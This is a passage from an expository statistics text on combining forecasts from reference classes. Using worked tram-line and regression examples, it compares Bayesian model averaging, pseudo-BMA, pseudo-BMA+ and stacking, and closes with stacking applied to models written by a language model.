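Here r is the true noise variance divided by σ², d is the distance between the two models' best predictions, and h² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. False certainty is therefore most likely when the models' best predictions are far apart, the models have a lot of flexibility they do not share, and both understate the noise.

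Reference classes with fixed forecasts have no flexibility, so the stability of their BMA weights depends mostly on how far apart the forecasts are. If two classes forecast 20% and 30%, and the true frequency is one at which both score equally, the log odds between them after 100 cases have a standard deviation of 2.3. One standard deviation corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, compared with 1,800 to 1 for forecasts of 10% and 40%. BMA is therefore least stable when the classes disagree most, which is also when a wrong choice between them does the most harm.

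Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a general version of the coin result and proposed computing the BMA weights on many bootstrap datasets and averaging them. In the record with 20 late lines out of 100, this raises class B's weight from under 1% to about 26%. In the record with 26, it lowers the weight from over 99% to about 77%. The averaged weights are much less sensitive to a few outcomes, but they do not solve the earlier problem, because a class that is closer to the truth by a fixed amount will still get nearly all the weight in nearly all the bootstrap datasets once there are enough cases.

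### Listing a class twice

Equal prior weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the forecaster draws up the list. Suppose a consultant adds road projects to the city's list a second time, under another name and with no new evidence. Each of the three entries now gets a prior weight of one third, so road projects get two thirds in total. The odds for class B fall from 5.5:1 to 2.7:1, and the forecast falls from 35% to 32%. If the consultant had repeated underground railways instead, the forecast would have risen to 37%.

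Near-duplicate classes are common. For example, road projects, motorway projects and road projects since 2000 may share most of their cases and give almost the same forecast. Ten versions of class A would together outweigh class B and bring the forecast down to 21%, even though class A has the worse score. Yao warns that BMA often performs disastrously when the list contains many similar, weak models.

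The forecaster can avoid this by dividing a single prior weight among the versions of a class. This works well for exact copies, but when classes only partly overlap, she has to judge how similar they are, and her judgment affects the forecast. The effect is greatest when there are few scored cases. With 400 lines, ten versions of class A would reduce the odds for class B from 24 million to 2.4 million, which makes no practical difference.

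### How wrong the list must be before BMA loses

All these problems arise when the list omits the true model, but such a list can be slightly or badly wrong. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, varied how wrong the list was and compared BMA with stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction best on data left out of the fitting. In his first experiment, three regression models each used three explanatory variables and shared none. He generated 100 observations at a time from four true models and measured the average squared error in the estimated coefficients.

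| Variables in the true model | Error of BMA | Error of stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly those of the first listed model | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| Two from the first model, one from each of the others | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Two from the first model, one from the second, one from none | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Two from the first model, two from none | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA did better when the true model was on the list, and stacking did better when the truth combined parts of several listed models, as in the tram example, where 25% lies between the two forecasts. In the last row, only one listed model was useful, so combining models helped little and BMA was again slightly ahead.

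BMA could lose its advantage quickly. In another experiment, the outcome was the sum of three variables, and the true model was on a list of five. BMA had an error of 0.043, and the best version of stacking had 0.045. Clarke then raised one of the variables to the power 0.8 and another to the power 1.2, so that no listed model was exactly right. BMA's error rose to 6.25, while the best version of stacking, now a different one, had an error of 4.53. That version's error had been 0.41 when the true model was on the list, almost ten times BMA's, so it was not the safer choice in general.

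A fuller list of models helped BMA. When Clarke surrounded the true model with three listed models, BMA's error was 0.09 higher than the best stacking method's. The difference fell to 0.05 with four models and 0.03 with five. When the list contained every combination of four variables, BMA was roughly level with the best version of stacking or slightly ahead, even if the true model included an extra term.

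The kind of omission mattered as well as its size. The listed models could approximate a squared term better than a square-root term. When the squared term was missing, BMA had lower error than one version of stacking, however large the term was. When the square-root term was missing, that version of stacking had 2.4 times BMA's error if the term was small but 0.7 times if it was large.

Clarke concluded that stacking is more robust in the most important settings, and Yao reports that later simulations agree. Clarke also stressed that his examples were narrow. Most used unrelated variables with similar amounts of variation, and he measured errors in regression coefficients instead of log scores for probabilities. The results still suggest that it is sensible for a forecaster to ask whether the truth is likely to match one class closely or lie somewhere between the classes. For tram lines,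 it seems much more plausible that the truth lies between them.

### Enlarging the list or widening the model

Defenders of BMA can reply that the method is not in error, because it is meant to identify which listed model generated the data and the forecaster is using it for something else. David Hogg made a related point in correspondence that the statistician Andrew Gelman published in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011). Hogg argued that scientists try to match the data with a simpler model, so a method that finds the closest one does what they want. This is a good defence if the aim is to find the best single description, but a city that wants an accurate probability doesn't need one.

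Yang and Zhu consider the reply that false certainty is a "user error", because the analyst should have put the true model on the list. In the coin example, adding a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 solves the problem. The same fix would work for the tram line. If the city found a third class with a forecast of 25%, then after 40 lines BMA would give it 86% of the weight and forecast 26%.

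It is hard to know which class to add. Yang and Zhu note that the equivalent step in biology is to include trees in which several species split at once, which may not be plausible. They add that biologists have spent three decades improving their models of evolution, and that extreme sensitivity to the model is undesirable in any method.

A forecaster can at least check whether the list of classes is missing something. Class B predicts 160 late lines in 400, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the observed 100 is six standard deviations below the prediction. Class A fits even worse. The weights alone would not show this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checks of this kind for automated researchers, so that they do not conclude a model is adequate just because it is preferred to its rivals. The check is much weaker with few cases. In the record of 40 lines, class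 B's prediction is off by only about two standard deviations.

Another option is to give the evidence less weight. Jewson describes methods that do this by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which makes the posterior distribution less concentrated. With a power of one half, the city's odds for class B after 40 lines fall from 5.5 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, and the forecast becomes 31%. After 400 lines the odds are still about 4,900 to 1, so the method delays the concentration but does not prevent it.

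Minka's solution was to keep Bayes' theorem and change the hypotheses. The forecaster assumes that a weighted combination of the classes, rather than a single class, generated all the data, and treats the weight as unknown. For the tram line, each possible weight for class B gives a frequency between 10% and 40%. If the forecaster starts with every weight equally likely, the record of 10 late lines in 40 leads to a forecast of about 26%, and 100 in 400 leads to 25%. More cases now improve the forecast, because the wider model contains the true frequency.

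Gelman prefers a similar approach, building one continuous model that includes the separate ones as special cases. The wider model can also be wrong. If tram lines opened late 50% of the time, no weighted average of 10% and 40% could match that rate. Yao adds that models built from mixtures often need a lot of computation and can be unstable when the sample is small or several components serve the same purpose. A forecaster with two fixed probabilities and one unknown weight avoids most of that computation, but a forecaster with a long list of classes does not. In the discussion below his post, Gelman suggested that those who mainly want good predictions might do better to choose the weights by minimizing prediction error directly.

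## Pseudo-BMA: weights from leave-one-out prediction

Pseudo-BMA keeps the formula of Bayesian model averaging but replaces each class's marginal likelihood with the product of its leave-one-out forecasts. This makes the weight of a class depend much less on the prior for an unknown rate, but does nothing to stop the weight from concentrating on one class. A variant, pseudo-BMA+, slows the concentration by averaging over random reweightings of the scored cases.

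### The expected log predictive density

Both versions try to estimate the expected log predictive density, or elpd. This is the total log score that a class would get, on average, on a new set of cases as large as the scored record. If a class forecasts q and the true frequency is f, then over n cases

elpd = n × [f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q)]

If a quarter of tram lines open late, the elpd for 40 new lines is −26.2 for road projects (class A) and −24.5 for underground railways (class B). If a fifth do, the elpds are −21.8 and −23.7, so class A is better. The difference between two classes' elpds is n times the difference between their KL divergences from the truth.

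Since nobody knows f, the forecaster uses the scored cases as a stand-in for future ones. The leave-one-out estimate for class k adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the class gave to each outcome when it had seen only the other outcomes:

elpd_loo,k = ln p_k(y₁ | the rest) + … + ln p_k(y_n | the rest)

Yao and colleagues define the pseudo-BMA weight as

w_k = exp(elpd_loo,k) / [exp(elpd_loo,1) + … + exp(elpd_loo,K)]

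The exponential turns a sum of logarithms back into a product of probabilities, so this is the BMA formula with equal prior weights and a different measure of fit.

The idea goes back to Hirotugu Akaike, who proposed in 1978 to weight models by exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is his information criterion. This quantity equals the model's maximum likelihood multiplied by e⁻¹ for each adjustable parameter. Wagenmakers and Farrell (2004), in *AIC model selection using Akaike weights*, recommended these weights to psychologists, who usually compared raw AIC values and found the differences hard to interpret. Leave-one-out scores and the AIC nearly agree in large samples, so pseudo-BMA weights and Akaike weights do too.

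The other source is Bayesian. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and in 1979 Seymour Geisser and William Eddy replaced each marginal likelihood with the product of leave-one-out predictions. Statisticians call the resulting ratio a pseudo-Bayes factor, but they also use the term for other methods that use part of the data to update the prior and the rest to compare the models. In *Some Bayesian predictive approaches to model selection*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Berger (2005) showed that many of these behave quite differently from ordinary Bayes factors in large samples.

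### A prior that changes the weight but hardly changes the forecast

Suppose the city has completed only 10 tram lines, 2 of which opened late, and the forecaster treats them as a separate class. The class's rate of late openings is unknown, so the forecaster needs a prior for it. A Beta(a, b) prior has the effect of adding virtual lines to the data, with a of them late and b punctual. Laplace's rule uses Beta(1, 1). A forecaster who wants the data to dominate the estimate might choose Beta(0.01, 0.01), because it adds almost no virtual lines.

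The marginal likelihood can be built up one line at a time. The forecaster predicts the first line from the prior alone, the second from the prior and the first line, and so on, then multiplies the ten probabilities. The order doesn't affect the product. With the two late lines first, Beta(1, 1) gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 8/11 = 1/495

and Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives

0.01/0.02 × 1.01/1.02 × 0.01/2.02 × 1.01/3.02 × … × 7.01/9.02 = 1/14,700

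The forecaster needs only two probabilities to compute the leave-one-out product, and both follow from a formula in Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. Removing a late line leaves 1 late line among 9, so the removed line is forecast to be late with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 9). Removing a punctual line leaves 7 punctual lines among 9, so the removed line is forecast to be punctual with probability (b + 7)/(a + b + 9). The products are (2/11)² × (8/11)⁸ for the first prior and (1.01/9.02)² × (7.01/9.02)⁸ for the second.

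| Prior for the rate | Marginal likelihood | Leave-one-out product | Forecast for the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 495 | 1 in 386 | 25% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 599 | 20% |
| Reduction | 30-fold | 1.6-fold | |

Most of the 30-fold reduction comes from the third factor in each chain. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts less than 5% of its probability on rates between 1% and 99%, although it looks neutral. After two late lines, it implies that almost every line will be late, so it gives the first punctual line a probability of 1 in 202, compared with 1 in 4 under Beta(1, 1). The leave-one-out product has no such factor because each forecast uses the nine other lines, which include both outcomes.

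Suppose the only rival is class B, whose fixed forecast of 40% gives this record a probability of 1 in 372. The change of prior then cuts the tram class's BMA weight from 43% to 2.5% and raises the pooled forecast from 34% to 39.5%. Under pseudo-BMA, the same change cuts the weight only from 49% to 38%, and the pooled forecast stays between 32% and 33%. The tram class's Akaike weight, which uses no prior, is 48%.

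Weakening the prior further, from Beta(0.01, 0.01) to Beta(0.001, 0.001), changes the class's forecast by about a twentieth of a percentage point and the leave-one-out product by less than 1%, but again divides the marginal likelihood by almost ten. Yao and his co-authors give a similar example with a normal prior centred on zero. If the data place a parameter between −1 and 1, widening the prior's scale from 10 to 100 or 1,000 barely affects the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100 respectively.

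The statistician Daniel Simpson explains the cause in a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. A prior and a likelihood together specify a way to generate data, and the marginal likelihood is the probability of generating the observed data that way. It therefore depends on the whole prior, including parts that nobody finds plausible and that the data soon rule out. *ELISA* (2026), which describes software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, notes that BMA inherits this sensitivity to the prior.

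This sensitivity can keep BMA from putting its full weight on the true model even when that model is on the list. Yao and his co-authors simulated data from a regression with 15 explanatory variables and compared 15 models, the first with one variable, the second with two, and so on up to the true model with all 15. In large samples, pseudo-BMA and almost every other method they tried put full weight on the true model. BMA did not, which they attributed to the priors on the coefficients.

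### Where leave-one-out weights still depend on the prior

The repair works in the tram example because both outcomes occur at least twice. If only 1 of the 10 lines had opened late, removing it would leave no late lines, and the forecast for the removed line would depend almost entirely on the prior. Its predicted chance of opening late would be 1 in 11 under Beta(1, 1) but 1 in 902 under Beta(0.01, 0.01). Switching from the first prior to the second would reduce the leave-one-out product 39-fold and the marginal likelihood only 17-fold, so pseudo-BMA would be more sensitive to the prior. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) lists weak priors combined with sparse data among the settings where leave-one-out prediction can fail. A forecaster with only one event on record should choose the virtual cases carefully, whichever method sets the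 weights.

Gronau and Wagenmakers found another kind of dependence, which more data do not remove. They compared a law, such as "all ravens are black", with a model in which the share of black ravens is unknown and has a uniform prior. After n black ravens and no others, the second model's leave-one-out probability that each raven is black is n/(n + 1). The product of these n probabilities approaches 1/e, or 0.37, so the law's pseudo-BMA weight approaches 0.73. This limit depends on the prior, and is 0.62 with Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 0.99 with Beta(1, 5). BMA's weight for the law approaches 1 in each case.

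Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that by then the models hardly differ. After 100 black ravens, the uniform prior gives the next one a 99% chance of being black, so a forecaster loses little by weighting the two models imperfectly. This answer is fair for ravens but less reassuring for a rare disaster, where the difference between a 0% and a 1% forecast may decide what people do.

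### Why fixed forecasts gain nothing

Classes A and B in the running example make fixed forecasts, so the leave-one-out product equals the marginal likelihood. Pseudo-BMA therefore gives class B the same weight as BMA does, however many lines the city scores.

The scored cases will often lie outside all the reference classes. Each class's forecast is then fixed in advance, and pseudo-BMA is the same as BMA with equal prior weights.

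Neither method accounts for the uncertainty in the scores. Class B's lead of 1.70 over 40 lines has a standard error of about 4.9, nearly three times the lead. Vehtari and colleagues liken a leave-one-out comparison to a paired difference test, in which an analyst would never report the difference without its standard error. They recommend pseudo-BMA+ over plain pseudo-BMA for this reason, and Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) agree in *Rejoinder* that the weights should reflect this variance where there is any.

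### Pseudo-BMA+ step by step

Pseudo-BMA+ measures the uncertainty with the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. This method keeps every case and gives each a random share of the total weight, whereas the ordinary bootstrap may draw a case more than once or not at all.

1. Draw a random set of case weights that sum to one from a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which every possible set of weights is equally likely. One way is to draw n numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum.
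2. For every class, multiply each case's leave-one-out log score by that case's weight, add the results, and multiply by n to return to the original scale. All classes must use the same case weights.
3. Convert the new totals into model weights with the pseudo-BMA formula.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times and average the model weights.

In the tram example, class B's lead and model weight in each draw depend only on the combined weight of the 10 late lines. That combined weight averages 25%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. When the late lines get 20%, class B trails by 1.88 and its model weight is 0.13. When they get 30%, it leads by 5.28 and its model weight is 0.995. Class B is ahead in about 61% of draws, and its average model weight is also about 0.61.

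| Scored lines | Late lines | Weight of class B, BMA and pseudo-BMA | Weight of class B, pseudo-BMA+ | Forecast from pseudo-BMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 25% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 28% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 400 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 36% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |

With 40 lines, the forecast is 3 points too high instead of 10. Yao and his co-authors say that pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+ both give the same weights as BMA in a simulation whose models also had fixed forecasts. That is true of pseudo-BMA, but their procedure for pseudo-BMA+ gives different weights whenever the cases differ in how much they favour one model.

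Pseudo-BMA+ also reduces BMA's false certainty when two classes are about equally wrong. In the record with 20 late lines out of 100, where BMA gives odds of 111 to 1 for class A, pseudo-BMA+ gives class B a weight of about 0.25. In the record with 26 late lines, where BMA strongly favours class B, pseudo-BMA+ gives class B about 0.77. These weights nearly match those from Huggins and Miller's method, because for fixed forecasts both methods average the BMA weights over resampled records.

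Yao and his co-authors also give a shortcut that avoids resampling, which is to deduct half of each class's standard error from its total score before exponentiating. They expect the bootstrap to work better because the scores are often highly skewed, and the tram example supports this. Class A's score has a standard error of 6.0 and class B's only 1.1, because class A does very badly on late lines and very well on the rest. The shortcut therefore deducts more from class A and raises class B's weight from 0.85 to 0.98, although the adjustment was meant to move that weight away from 1.

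Researchers can compute all these weights with the R package loo. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities*, used it to calculate pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+ and stacking weights for six models of joint extremes, which they applied to two fire weather indices. *To select or not to select* (2026) reports that when two models are compared on a small sample, such weights often stay above zero for both. This makes it harder to pick one model at a strict threshold, but it may not harm a combined forecast.

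### What pseudo-BMA+ leaves unrepaired

As the table shows, the weight still drifts to one class. Class B's expected lead grows faster than its variation across draws, so class A leads in fewer and fewer of them. BMA gives class B 99% of the weight after about 110 lines, and pseudo-BMA+ does so after about 1,800. A forecaster with a few dozen scored cases may never notice the drift, but extra evidence still makes the forecast worse.

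Duplicated classes still gain weight. If the city lists road projects ten times, the pseudo-BMA+ forecast after 40 lines falls from 28% to 23%, a smaller shift than under BMA.

The bootstrap can only reweight outcomes that have occurred. Suppose an insurer compares annual crash forecasts of 0.1% and 0.3% on 50 aircraft-years without a crash. The lower forecast gains the same small advantage in every year, so every set of case weights gives the same total, and the lower forecast gets a weight of 0.525 under both versions of pseudo-BMA. The bootstrap therefore shows no uncertainty, but only because the record contains one kind of outcome. A single crash would reverse the ranking.

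Even in mixed records, the method may moderate the weights too little, because, as Vehtari and colleagues point out, simple estimates of the variance of cross-validation scores tend to be too low. Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, examines three situations in which the stated uncertainty can be unreliable: models with very similar predictions, models that fit badly, and small samples. Forecasters who weight reference classes will often have both badly fitting models and small samples.

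The drift and the duplication have the same cause as in BMA. Both versions of pseudo-BMA score each class separately and never score the pooled forecast.

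## Stacking: choosing the weights that make the combined forecast best

Stacking chooses the weights that give the linear pool the best leave-one-out score. BMA and pseudo-BMA don't use the pool's score to set their weights. In the tram example, stacking gives each class half the weight, so the combined forecast is 25%, the true frequency, whether the city scores 40 lines or 400.

### Scoring the pool instead of each class

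The forecaster starts from a table with a row for each scored case and a column for each class. Each entry is the class's leave-one-out probability for the outcome that occurred. The tram example has 40 rows of only two kinds.

| Outcome | Lines | Class A: road projects | Class B: underground railways | Pool with weight w on class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year late | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.3w |
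| Not that late | 30 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.3w |

If p_ik is the entry for case i and class k, stacking finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximize

ln(w₁p₁₁ + … + w_K p_1K) + … + ln(w₁p_n1 + … + w_K p_nK)

BMA uses the same kind of table, but it multiplies the entries down each column to get one number per class, then weights the classes in proportion to those numbers. Stacking first averages across each row, then adds up the logarithms of those averages. In BMA, a class that did badly on a few cases has a low column product, however well the other classes predicted those cases. In stacking's row averages, a good forecast from one class makes up for a bad one from another.

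For the tram lines, stacking maximizes 10 ln(0.1 + 0.3w) + 30 ln(0.9 − 0.3w). This total is highest when the pool's forecast equals the observed share of late lines, 10/40, so w is 0.5. The average log score per line is then −0.562 for the pool, compared with −0.612 for class B and −0.655 for class A. With 100 late lines in 400, the stacking weight and average scores stay the same, but BMA moves practically all its weight to class B and forecasts 40%.

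This comparison favors the pool, because the city chose the pool's weight using the same 40 lines. If the city chooses the weight for each line from the other 39, the pool's average falls to −0.589, which is still better than either class's average. The stacked forecast is also less sensitive to chance than BMA's. With 8 late lines instead of 10, the stacked forecast falls from 25% to 20%, while BMA's falls from 35% to 14%.

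### A simple algorithm

The logarithm of a weighted average is a concave function of the weights, and so is a sum of such logarithms. This means that the total score has no false peaks, so a method that keeps improving the score will not get stuck below the best one. The expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard statistical method, needs only arithmetic here:

1. Give every class a positive starting weight, such as 1/K.
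2. For each case, multiply each class's weight by its entry in the table and divide by the total for that row. The result is the class's share of the credit for that case.
3. Average each class's shares over all the cases to get its new weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the weights stop changing.

No round can lower the pool's score. Suppose the city starts with a weight of 0.8 on class B, which gives a pooled forecast of 34%. Class B's share of the credit is 0.32/0.34, or 0.94, for each late line and 0.48/0.66, or 0.73, for each of the others. The average over all 40 lines is 0.78, which becomes class B's new weight. The weight falls to 0.62 after 10 rounds, 0.54 after 20 and 0.51 after 30. A class that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so every starting weight must be positive.

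General-purpose optimizers are faster, and Yao and colleagues start theirs from the pseudo-BMA+ weights.

The forecaster can check the weights by dividing each class's entry by the pool's entry in every row and averaging the ratios. At the best weights, the average is 1 for every class with a positive weight and at most 1 for the rest. A class can therefore score well on its own and still get no weight if the other classes predict the same cases as well or better.

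### Constant base rates add nothing to the observed frequency

The tram result is less impressive than it looks, because the city could have got the same 25% forecast by counting its late lines and ignoring both classes. Each class gives every line the same forecast, so the combined forecast is also constant. The best constant forecast for any record is the observed frequency, and stacking finds weights that reproduce it.

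With three or more such classes, the weights are not unique. Suppose the city adds a class of bridge projects with a forecast of 20%. Weights of 50% on roads and 50% on underground railways still give 25%, but so do weights of 75% on bridges and 25% on underground railways. Bridges can have any weight from zero to 75% without changing the pool's forecast or score, so the weights can't be read as a measure of how relevant each class is.

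Stacking also can't match an observed frequency outside the range of the classes' forecasts. If half of the tram lines had opened late, it would have put all the weight on class B and forecast 40%. So if stacking puts all the weight on the class with the highest or lowest forecast, the list may be missing a class, although this always happens when the record contains no events.

### Where stacking adds information

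Stacking becomes more useful when each class's forecast varies from case to case. Suppose the city replaces its two constant classes with two models. One uses past projects by similar contractors and forecasts 10% for an experienced contractor and 40% for a new one. The other uses past projects on similar routes and forecasts 10% for open ground and 40% for a dense city centre. The 40 tram lines fall into four groups of 10.

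| Contractor | Route | Contractor model | Route model | Late lines out of 10 | Stacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Open ground | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Experienced | Dense centre | 10% | 40% | 3 | 30% |
| New | Open ground | 40% | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| New | Dense centre | 40% | 40% | 4 | 40% |

Stacking gives the route model two thirds of the weight. The pool's average log score is −0.527, compared with −0.544 for the route model, −0.589 for the contractor model and −0.562 for a constant forecast of 25%. Only the two middle groups affect the weight, because the models agree about the others. The pool matches all four groups exactly in this invented record, which would rarely happen with real data.

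After 40 lines, BMA's odds for the route model are 6 to 1. After 400 lines with the same proportions, they would be about 60 million to 1, and the contractor model would have almost no influence, even though it improves the forecasts.

The pool still can't go above the higher of the two forecasts for any line. If 6 of the 10 lines with a new contractor and a dense route had been late, the stacked forecast for that group would have stayed at 40%, although two separate risks may well add up. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) gives a regression example of this limit. The outcome depends on two unrelated variables, and each model includes only one. The best prediction adds the two models' predictions, but weights that sum to one give each model a half, so the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Le and Clarke therefore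 prefer to drop the sum-to-one restriction when combining point predictions. A forecaster combining probabilities can't simply do the same, because the result might not be a probability.

Another way to gain from varied cases is to make each model's weight depend on the features of the case, as Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2022) do in *Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*. They found that stacking helps most when different models do well on different kinds of case.

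### From point predictions to whole distributions

The statistician David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed it for regression in 1996. Both combined point predictions, such as an expected delay in months, and early users generally chose the weights that minimized the squared leave-one-out error. In 1998 Padhraic Smyth and Wolpert applied stacking to estimates of probability distributions, and in 2011 the economists John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed choosing weights by log score for time series. In 2018 Yao and colleagues extended stacking to the predictive distributions of Bayesian models in general. Their method works with any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting probabilities they don't believe, but they recommend the log score.

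Their first simulation shows why the whole distribution matters. The data come from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1), so none of them is true. BMA moves all its weight to the nearest model, N(3, 1), as the sample grows.

Stacking by squared error gets the mean right because it matches the average of the data, but many sets of weights match that average equally well. For example, an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(6, 1) has a mean of 3.5 but two separate peaks. In the simulation, this method produced a broad, uneven distribution that looked nothing like the true one.

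Stacking by log score combined neighbouring models. For instance, a mixture of 60% N(3, 1) and 40% N(4, 1) has the right mean and a KL divergence from the true distribution of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for N(3, 1) alone. Over 500 repetitions, with up to 200 observations each, stacking by log score predicted new data better than BMA and stacking by squared error at every sample size except the smallest.

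They also held the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the list. BMA's predictions got worse as it gave that model increasing weight, while the stacked forecast hardly changed. An exact copy adds a column the table already contains, so it can't improve the pool. Likewise, listing road projects ten times would leave the city's stacked forecast at 25%.

Yao and colleagues note that no mixture of the eight models can recover the true distribution. Mixing two normal distributions that have the same spread but different means always gives a wider distribution than either one. In a comment published with the paper, the forecasting researcher Robert Winkler and three co-authors proposed averaging the distributions' quantiles instead, median with median and 90th percentile with 90th percentile. A 60–40 average of the quantiles of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) gives exactly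 N(3.4, 1). Stacking has a disadvantage for waiting times or costs, because a pool of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too wide. A single yes-or-no event has no such quantiles to average, but pooling calibrated probabilities linearly also tends to leave the result too close to the middle, and the commenters suggested transforming the probabilities before combining them.

### How stacking performed in regressions

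Yao and colleagues adapted their main regression test from Breiman. The outcome depended weakly on each of 15 variables, which together accounted for four fifths of its variation. They compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeated each experiment 100 times and scored the combined predictions on 200 new observations.

In the M-open version, each of the 15 models used a single variable, so every model was badly incomplete. Stacking by log score did best, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat plain pseudo-BMA, which performed about as well as BMA. BMA was better than choosing a single model, but this advantage disappeared in large samples as BMA's weights concentrated on one model.

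In the M-closed version, BMA did not settle on the true model, but stacking gave that model its full weight as the sample grew, so the stacked forecast eventually matched the true model's. Stacking was unstable in very small samples, where the leave-one-out scores were unreliable.

They also tried stacking on real data from Bangladesh, where many wells contain arsenic. Eight models predicted whether each of 3,020 households switched to a safer well, using the distance to the nearest safe well, the arsenic level and two facts about the household. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model that allowed curved relationships, but it gave 9% to the simplest one.

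The simple model helped even though the flexible model includes it as a special case. In the flexible model, the probability of switching fell with distance for households very close to a safe well, and followed a more complicated curve farther away. Yao and colleagues attribute such swings at the edge of the data to the type of curve used, and the simple model partly smoothed them out. The example shows how a weaker class can correct a fault in a stronger one, but Yao and colleagues did not report a test on new households.

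The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, commenting on the paper, found a case where stacking still went wrong. The true relationship between two variables was flat, and half the observations had no noise. The candidate models were polynomials of increasing degree, none of which allowed for the noise-free observations. With 50 observations, stacking predicted a curve that did not exist, though the error was less severe than BMA's. Stacking needed about 80 observations to do as well as their preferred method, which gives the data less weight, and BMA needed about 120. They kept only datasets on which the software's diagnostic was satisfactory, and acknowledged that this could have biased the result.

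They explained that a mixture of bad models can have a good log score but a poor average prediction. This can matter when the outcome is an amount or a date. It matters less for a yes-or-no event, because the forecast is a single probability, so a forecast close to the truth in KL divergence must also be close to the true probability.

### In what sense stacking is Bayesian

Three other commenters, Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West, asked whether stacking was "really Bayesian". It has no prior over the classes, and its weights are not probabilities that a class is true. Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen had proposed an answer in 2013, in *Bayesian model averaging in the M-open framework*, by treating the choice of weights as a decision. A Bayesian decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and here the action is to issue a particular pool. That loss depends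 on the unknown distribution of future cases, so Clyde and Iversen replaced it with the average leave-one-out loss in the record, which leads to stacking.

Le and Clarke proved that, for any fixed set of weights, the difference between the average leave-one-out loss and the expected loss on the next case shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. They proved this for squared error, absolute error and the negative log score. With enough cases, stacking is therefore approximately the best decision among the available pools.

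The proof assumes that cases are independent, which a forecaster should doubt if one contractor built many of the tram lines. It also doesn't show how many cases are enough. The expected loss comes from a predictive distribution averaged over the listed models, so the forecaster has to accept that average as a stand-in for her beliefs about future cases.

Le and Clarke also restrict the result to M-complete problems. They reserve the term M-open for problems with no true model, where an expected loss has no meaning. This is stricter than the usual definition, under which a true process may exist although nobody can write it down. A forecaster who believes that tram lines have some true but unknown chance of opening late may therefore still be able to use the result, even if she would call her problem M-open. For problems that are M-open in the strict sense, Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat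 Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, suggest interpreting a prior weight as a judgement of how likely a given predictor is to be the best one to use, which need not be a belief that the predictor is true.

### A prior over combinations

A more conventional Bayesian approach is to put a prior on the weights. Minka proposed this as a way to repair BMA, and Monteith and co-authors developed it in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011). The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the likelihood of its pool, then averages the pools' forecasts in proportion to these products. Monteith and co-authors tested several versions on a range of classification problems and found that they generally outperformed BMA.

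Unlike stacking, which uses only the best-scoring weights, this method accounts for how uncertain the weights are, but its forecast again depends on the prior. If the city lists road projects twice and gives every division of weight among the three entries equal prior probability, this method's forecast after 40 lines falls from about 26% to 23%, while stacking's stays at 25%. With 400 lines, the repetition changes this method's forecast by less than half a percentage point.

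Estimating the weights together with each model's parameters is harder. Yao and colleagues tried this with three regression models and samples of up to 50 observations. The joint model took about 30 times as long as stacking or pseudo-BMA+ and predicted worse than both at every sample size.

### Stacking models written by a language model

Recent work has applied stacking to candidates that no human chose. In Large Language Bayes, which Justin Domke proposed in 2025, a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many statistical models for it. The original version combines these models by BMA. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces BMA with a form of stacking that penalizes departures from the BMA weights.

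The researchers tested it on the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, they had a language model write 250 candidate programs, then discarded duplicates and programs that did not run. They used 20 counties to set the weights and 10 others to test the predictions.

| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score of BMA | Test score of stacking |
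|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

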